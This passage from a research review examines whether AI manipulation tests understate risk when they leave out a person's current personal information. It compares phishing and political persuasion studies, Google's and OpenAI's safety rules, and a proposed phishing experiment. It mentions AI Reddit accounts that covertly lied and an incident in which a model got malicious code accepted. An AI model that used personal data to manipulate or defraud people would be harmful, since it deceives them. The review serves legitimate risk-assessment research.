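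The success rate also depended heavily on which model played the target and judged the result. With the same people, histories and persuader, the best method succeeded 49% of the time when GPT-5 nano filled both roles, but only 10% when a Qwen model did.

Another check held the judge fixed and gave three models the same person, conversation and message. The models agreed on whether the person would fully accept the argument in 89% to 96% of cases, but mostly because they nearly always refused. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.06 to 0.16. The histories therefore make the targets more consistent with their written material without leading different models to the same decision.

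The histories also seem to have had limited influence on who gave in. With the simplest persuasion method and DeepSeek as the target, the gap between the most and least persuadable of the five people on a topic averaged 46 percentage points. Each person had only three conversations, so chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 46 points even if all 1,000 people had been equally persuadable. With the best method, the gap was 68 points, compared with about 61 expected by chance, so real differences between people may have played a larger part. These estimates are rough because some topics were harder than others.

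Human readers found the histories convincing. Three graduate students read 400 conversations without knowing which test they came from, and rated the personal reasons as clearer than those in an earlier test. But the students were judging whether the targets seemed believable, and Zhuang and colleagues did not compare the targets' decisions with those of real people who had the same experiences. The mixed results of Han and colleagues, and the poor predictions in the study of AI "wardens" described earlier, are reasons to doubt that the decisions would match.

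The dataset could support a more relevant test. It includes 4,522 invented social media posts and a public profile for each person, which a persuader could read as a fraudster would read Instagram, but the persuader did not receive them in the success tests. Giving the persuader the posts in half the conversations would show how much they help with simulated targets, though not how much they would help with real people.

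### What Google's rules require

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported at the time that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues describe this work in detail, and some of their results had already appeared in the model card released with Gemini 3 Pro.

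Google's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. They define a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

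Google assesses a new frontier model against its critical levels before first releasing it outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Manipulation is one of the critical levels, so the assessment must cover it. The rules don't specify how Google must assess manipulation or commit it to another experiment with people, and the manipulation section does not mention web search, personal data or memory.

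Google generally aims to test models with suitable "scaffolding" and other additions, meaning the software and tools around a model, to assess the systems that people are likely to build with it. These additions could include a mailbox connection or a web search, but nothing in the published method of the nine studies suggests that the researchers included either.

Two months after the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, Google added Personal Intelligence, which connects its assistant to mail and other apps. Under the framework, a new assessment depends on whether a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better. Connecting the same model to Ines's mailbox gives it information about her but does not change the model, so on this wording the connection alone would not require a new manipulation test. Google also monitors its models after release and could notice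 problems that way.

### OpenAI's move from testing to monitoring

OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasiveness under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It stopped in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion.

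OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

Manipulation returned in 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

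The new document does not commit OpenAI to a manipulation test before release. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It defines three capability levels for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. The highest cyberattack level explicitly accounts for a model equipped with tools, but the manipulation section does not similarly address a model equipped with personal data.

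| Document | Manipulation test before release | Web search, personal data or memory in that test |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | An assessment, in no fixed form | Not mentioned for manipulation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | None, as persuasion is handled elsewhere | Does not apply |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No commitment to one | Not mentioned for manipulation |

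OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. The argument is reasonable for influence operations, which may involve many accounts and become visible only once the model is in use. Monitoring also covers conversations in which the model actually has a memory of the user or access to their email, which laboratory tests have mostly left out.

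But monitoring can find manipulation only after it has begun, and a well-personalized message may look like ordinary help. If an assistant mentions Ines's delayed flight while recommending an expensive hotel, a reviewer can't tell from the message alone whether the advice is good. An experiment can compare her choice with those of similar people whose assistant didn't know about the delay.

### Why the EU's definition is hard to test

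According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's binding AI Act and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for developers both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act, for instance, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Such a definition is hard to apply before release, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model can. They have to use small stand-ins for harm, such as a donation from a participant's bonus. Akbulut and colleagues therefore argue that tests should also count manipulative behaviour, which researchers can observe in advance.

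The Code does not seem to have led developers to a common test. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also its public summary of how it follows the Code, so the company evidently believes it can comply without committing to a manipulation test before release. Google ran large experiments with people, but they did not include the personal information that its assistant can now use.

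## Why the results differ, and whether tests without current knowledge understate the risk

Leaving personal information out of a manipulation test matters only if the information would have made the model more persuasive, and the experimental results on this conflict. The table lists the main cases, ordered roughly from stable information to information the system gathered as it went along.

| Case | What the system knew | How current it was | Outcome | Compared with | Effect |
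|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's policy studies | Only the conversation | No prior facts | Changed sides | Written cards | 31% to 49% |
| Reddit field test | Traits guessed from old posts | Stable | Comments that changed a mind | Same AI, no profile | 17% to 18% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Stable | Agreement after a debate | GPT-4 without them | Odds up 49% (−3% to +128%) |
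| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting view, reasons, demographics | Mostly stable | Attitude, 0 to 100 | Same AIs without them | +0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Field of work, hobbies | Stable | Lost confidence in experts | Same neutral assistant without them | 7.6 points less persuasive |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics, values | Stable | Reconsidered a stock ranking | Same AI without them | 35% to 59% |
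| Wachowiak and colleagues | Personality, knowledge of the subject | Stable | Followed a hidden goal | Same assistant without them | +1.2 points (−11 to +14) |
| Czybik and colleagues | Five web pages | Mostly stable | Clicks | Generic emails to similar people | 5.9% to 10.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Web search results | Partly current | Stated clicks | Same models without search | 22% to 27%; 10% to 20% |
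| Heiding and colleagues | Usually two to five web sources | Partly current | Clicks | A generic spam email | 12% to 54% |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Up to 20 Instagram posts | Up to a year old | Strangers' suspicion, 1 to 5 | Real phishing emails | 4.44 to 2.75 |
| Francia and colleagues | A coworker and a shared project | Current | Stated clicks | Same model without these two facts | 36% to 43% |
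| Zhan and colleagues | What users told the chatbot | Live | Personal facts disclosed | A chatbot that chatted normally | Far more disclosed |
| Bi and colleagues | Face, speech, surroundings, social media | Live | Would open a photo link | Nothing | 93% |
| Mythos 5 incident | The maintainer's projects, then the replies | Live | Malicious code accepted | Nothing | Failed once |

Only eight of the fifteen cases compare the same AI with and without the information: the Reddit test and the studies by Salvi, Hackenburg, Yazan, Rahman, Wachowiak, Kim and Francia. The other seven either changed something else as well or made no comparison.

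Among the eight, personal information added about half a point to political persuasion in the only study large enough to measure the effect precisely. In phishing, personal information added 5 to 10 points to the share of people who said they would click on a fraudulent email. There is therefore still a gap between phishing and politics, but it is smaller than in the headline figures.

### Clicks against opinions

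Part of the gap could arise because some experiments measure clicks and others measure attitudes. A small push can produce many extra clicks if many people were already close to clicking. Suppose that people's inclination to click follows a bell curve and that they click when it passes a threshold. Raising the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, as in Braunschweig, then takes a push of about 0.3 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point attitude scale have a standard deviation of 30, the same push would move them by about 9 points, roughly twenty times the 0.43 points that personal data added in the British political experiments. Even if half of the push in Braunschweig came from the different offers in the emails, the remainder would be about ten times as large as the political effect.

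Clicking may also be easier to influence because it takes only a second and few people have a settled view about it beforehand. Czybik and colleagues asked people who had clicked what they expected to get from it. Recipients of the automatically personalized emails rated curiosity 4.0 out of 5 on average, and avoiding problems 1.4. Only 14 of them answered, so this evidence is barely more than anecdotal.

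Actions are not generally easier to change than opinions, though. In the DeepMind studies, the AI changed beliefs more than it changed what people did with their money. Rahman's participants readily reconsidered their ranking of three similar stocks, whereas personal references had no detectable effect on how Yazan's participants voted on a flood barrier. How settled the person is and how much the action requires of them probably matter more than whether the AI is trying to change an action or an opinion. An AI with personal data might therefore be better at getting an undecided voter to sign a petition today than at changing a committed voter's opinion, but no experiment has compared the two.

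### False identities against open arguments

A personal fact makes a fraudulent email more believable. If a message to Ines, the accounts clerk, names the hotel where she is staying for her conference, she may assume it comes from the hotel or the organizers. But the hotel's name is not evidence for either side of an argument about the four-day week.

Several results fit this explanation. Students in the 2005 Indiana experiment gave their passwords far more often when the email seemed to come from a friend. Posing as a friend or colleague also helped the attackers in Xu's simulation, and mentioning a coworker seemed to help in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

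The Reddit test is not a clear counterexample, even though the AI accounts hid what they were and the profiles hardly helped. The system used the profiles to tailor its arguments and did not pose as anyone the user knew. Hiding the AI may also have made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested AI against debaters and canvassers, cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

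If personal facts work as credentials, they should become weaker evidence that a message is genuine as they become easier to obtain. Suppose half of all genuine messages about Ines's trip name her hotel, but only 1% of fraudulent ones do. Naming the hotel then multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by 50. Once AI agents allow 40% of fraudulent messages to name it, the factor drops to 1.25, and she should almost ignore the detail. People may take years to notice such a change. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people to treat personal details as claims to check.

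### Current facts against stable traits

None of the political experiments set out to give the AI situational context, so their small effects might be partly due to trait data being of little use. That can't be the whole explanation, because trait data seem to have helped both the Braunschweig emails and Rahman's investment adviser.

There is some evidence that current facts add more. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, stated clicks rose most with the coworker and the shared project. But a shared project is both current and little known to outsiders, so either property could explain the larger rise.

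The results fit better with the idea that a fact about a person helps persuade them when it is relevant to the request. A cautious temperament is relevant to choosing a stock, and a conference is relevant to an email about expenses, but neither has much to do with whether the government should nationalize the railways. In Maroni's small test with students, too, who clicked seemed to depend on whether the topic was relevant to them. If this is right, situational context will help little with most political arguments and a lot with requests that concern the person's own day.

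### What a conversation reveals anyway

An AI that talks with someone for nine minutes can find out what it needs to know, so a profile might add little. Someone sending a phishing email doesn't have that chance. If this explained the difference in results, profiles should help most in political messages that people only read.

Tests without current knowledge don't seem to understate the risk. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for single messages tailored to people's attributes, even though the model couldn't ask the reader anything. In the British conversations, the instruction to draw out people's views before arguing was the least persuasive of the eight.

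Conversation did increase persuasion overall. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o shifted attitudes 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, a gain of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. Some of this may come from the model learning about the person, but a conversation also leaves room for many more facts. People also tend to bring up their own reasons for their view during a conversation, so giving the model those reasons in advance may be redundant.

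Of the four explanations, false identity has the best support. The importance of current facts remains mostly untested.

### The case that tests understate the risk

Tests for dangerous capabilities are normally meant to establish what a model could do for a capable and determined user. A hacking test without internet access would tell us little about what attackers with access could do. By the same reasoning, a manipulation test should give the model the information that a deployed agent could obtain, which is now a lot. An agent can compile a long profile of a researcher in minutes, and an assistant with access to its user's mail can read about a cancelled flight soon after the announcement. Google's published method does not mention giving the model this kind of information.

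Even a little information seems to help. Five web pages per person seem to have been enough to raise clicks in Braunschweig, and the human expert made better use of the same pages than the models did. Neither the expert nor the models had access to a calendar or a mailbox.

A test that finds a small average effect across ordinary participants could also miss most of the harm if a few well-researched messages cause it. Czybik and colleagues cite a report by the security company Barracuda Networks in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such emails, and because attackers choose valuable targets, the personal details in the emails may not explain the whole difference.

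*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, gives another reason to think that tests understate the risk. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the covert Reddit experiment, the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. Linch considers the Reddit figure more realistic, partly because real manipulators would use equally unscrupulous methods.

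This comparison doesn't support the argument about personal information, since generic comments on Reddit did almost as well as personalized ones. The two percentiles also measure different things, as one is based on contractors' judgments of argument quality and the other on whether Reddit users said a comment had changed their mind. Still, a test that forbids lying may underestimate how persuasive a model is when it lies freely, as some of the Reddit accounts did.

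A larger weakness of this argument is that leaving information out of a test lowers the result only if the information would have helped the AI persuade. Personal references made Yazan's neutral assistant less effective. Tests can also overstate the AI's influence, because they pay people to listen. Suppose that withholding personal information lowers the AI's measured persuasion by 2 points, while paying people for their attention raises it by 10. The test would then overstate the AI's influence in the world, even though it understates the effect of personal information.

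How much the omission matters also depends on the test's purpose. A company that only wants to know whether its new model is more manipulative than the old one can withhold information from both, provided both would gain equally from it. The difference between the Braunschweig models and the human expert suggests that one model could gain more than the other. A company that wants to know whether a model has reached a fixed danger level, as Google's rules require, needs a test that resembles the system people will use.

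### The case that they do not

The best evidence on the other side is the small gain from personal data in political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the data a campaigner would most want, but other changes mattered far more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, and they estimate that using ten times as much computing power in initial training adds about 1.6 points. A laboratory with a limited budget might therefore learn more about the worst case by trying several prompts and training methods than by collecting personal data.

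That is a good argument about opinions on public policy. It is much weaker for fraud, or for an assistant that recommends a hotel, because the experiments included no such requests and no systematic information about people's current circumstances.

People with the longest profiles in Braunschweig clicked least, which is a reason not to judge a test by the amount of data it supplies. But the result doesn't show that a few well-chosen current facts would be useless. Apart from the problems described earlier, a long profile may contain little current information. A professor's page, for example, may list thirty years of publications and nothing about this week.

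Sceptics also argue more broadly that, even without personal information, AI changes minds far more in experiments than it seems to in the world. If they are right, adding more information to the tests might only widen that gap.

### Large effects in experiments, small ones in the midterms

The experimental effects are large. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for similar effects in the November 2026 American midterm elections and found very little.

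According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, so if the advertisements had worked, one would expect Republicans to have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This polling argument is weak. The experiments tested conversations with AI, so they don't imply that advertisements made with AI would be especially persuasive. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and they already include the effect of any advertisements people saw before answering. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

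Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, about what a conversation achieves in experiments, the average shift among all the voters on the list would be 0.17 points. So a chatbot can be as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still make almost no difference to an election.

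The cost of reaching people also limits how much campaigns save by using AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI makes the conversation itself almost free, but a campaign still has to pay to reach each voter. Simon concludes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

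Keeping people in a conversation may be easier than getting them to start one. Participants in the British experiments could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had signed up for a paid survey and may have felt they ought to continue.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China and Iran. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and successful ones may be better hidden.

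Linch gives this kind of evidence more weight than the experiments and guesses that AI is currently between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. The guess is reasonable, but it covers everything from diplomacy to comedy and doesn't depend on what the AI knows about its target.

The shortage of attention may strengthen the case for testing situational context. Ines is less likely to ignore a text from an unknown number if it is about her delayed flight than if it is about tax policy. An experiment that pays everyone to listen can't detect this advantage, but a phishing experiment can, because it counts everyone who was sent the email, including those who never opened it. This could be another reason personal information seems to matter more in phishing than in politics.

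The gap between laboratory and real-world results also varies across uses of AI. The Braunschweig clicks came from real inboxes, so they don't need to be discounted as if people had been paid to pay attention. Assistants don't have to win attention, because their users come to them. Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, and the absence of a visible effect there is weak evidence about fraud. Evidence on real fraud is also limited. Francia and colleagues note that industry reports count different things, from complaints to confirmed breaches, and so can't establish whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

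### What personalization adds to a whole campaign

Coverage limits fraudsters too, as a simple estimate based on the Braunschweig experiment shows. Suppose an attacker can personalize emails for 3,310 of the 7,741 employees, and that 10.0% of these people click. The other 4,431 receive a generic email, and 3.9% of them click:

(3,310 × 0.100 + 4,431 × 0.039) ÷ 7,741 = 504 ÷ 7,741 ≈ 6.5%

Sending everyone generic emails would get about 302 clicks at the same 3.9% click rate. Personalization multiplies clicks by about 2.6 among the people it reaches, but by only 1.7 across the whole campaign.

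The estimate wrongly assumes that the two groups would be equally likely to click on a generic email. People with public information clicked more often on generic emails too. The estimate also leaves out 700 people for whom the attacker could have personalized emails but whom the researchers used for other comparisons. Correcting both problems gives the figures from the earlier section, about 7.1% with personalization and 4.8% without, a relative gain of about one half.

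Situational context would probably apply to even fewer people, because on any given day most employees have no trip or delivery that a stranger could discover. Suppose a tenth of the staff have one, all of them are among the 3,310, and emails about these events match the handwritten emails' click rate of 24.2%. The campaign's click rate would then rise from 6.5% to 7.9%. An assistant connected to its users' mailboxes doesn't have this limitation, because it has current facts about every user.

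### The missing experiment

None of the studies varied only how current the information was. An experiment could do this by collecting three sets of facts for each participant and randomly choosing which one to give the model.

| Facts given to the model | Example for Ines | What a comparison with current facts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The conference she is attending this week | |
| Outdated | The conference she attended last year | Whether the facts have to be recent |
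| Another person's | A trade fair that someone else is attending this week | Whether they have to be true of her |

The model, its instructions, the type of sender, the request and the number of facts would have to stay the same. The model should also treat every set of facts as current, since it might otherwise write a different kind of email when given old facts. A fourth group whose emails used no personal facts would show how much personalization adds in total.

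People who have spotted one test email may be more careful with the next, which is one possible reason why clicks on NIST's repeated parcel notice fell. Sending each participant only one of the three versions avoids this problem but requires more participants than sending everyone all three.

Suppose outdated facts produce a click rate of 10% and current facts 13%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

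n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770 people.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the 80% chance. Three groups would need about 5,300 people, more than the 4,010 in Braunschweig who had any public information. Adjusting for two comparisons instead of one would raise the number per group to about 2,150. If current facts raised the rate to 15%, about 680 people per group would be enough for a single comparison.

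If current and outdated facts worked equally well, the existing studies with trait data would be a better guide to the risk than they now appear. If current facts worked clearly better, tests without them would miss part of the risk. If facts about someone else also worked as well as current ones, any specific detail might be enough to make a message look credible. That seems unlikely, given how often people in the survey by Francia and colleagues rejected emails because of a wrong detail.

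Researchers could run a version for assistants without any fraud. They would pick one of three equally good hotels at random and have the assistant recommend it, giving the assistant access to the user's calendar in only some cases. They would then count how often people took the recommendation. Because the hotel would be chosen before the assistant saw the calendar, the result would show whether personal facts help it to push an arbitrary option.

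### Consent and data protection

The phishing version would need recent facts about thousands of people and, ideally, participants who don't expect a test. These requirements conflict, and earlier studies resolved this in different ways.

Francia and colleagues prioritized consent by using a survey in which participants knew that the emails were fake. They rejected a field experiment because it would have meant sending deceptive messages to real workplaces. As a result, the clicks they recorded were only stated intentions. They asked participants for only a coworker's first name and a project that wasn't confidential, since the coworker had not agreed to take part. They plan to delete the identifiable records by the end of May 2028.

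In Braunschweig, employees did not give consent and could not withdraw, because the experiment was part of mandatory security training. An elected staff council approved the training, and the data protection officers of both institutions approved the research under European privacy law. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could be punished for clicking, which also meant they could not remove one person's result afterwards. Czybik and colleagues describe this as a compromise for their own setting, not a template for others.

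Heiding and colleagues chose something in between, telling participants to expect marketing emails but not phishing. A larger experiment could be more open by asking people to agree to receive simulated fraud at some point in the next six months and to share selected calendar entries during that period. The long wait would give them time to stop watching for it, and they could withdraw at any point before the email went out.

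Using current facts in test emails creates risks that using a list of publications doesn't. A false message about a delayed flight could make someone miss the real one, and a message about an illness or a divorce could cause distress even if the researchers explained it within minutes. Researchers would have to exclude such subjects, check each email before the facts went out of date, and decide where to process the data. Czybik's team ran models on its own computers, partly for privacy, and had to use weaker ones. Francia's team sent participants' details to OpenAI, which may keep such data for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse.

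Sending one group emails based on another person's facts raises a privacy problem, because an email built from a colleague's calendar would reveal that colleague's plans to a stranger. Invented facts of the same kind would avoid this and should work equally well, since the facts only need to be untrue of the recipient. People willing to share their calendars may be more trusting than those who refuse, which could make all the click rates too high. Random assignment would still make the comparison between the three sets of facts fair for the people who took part.
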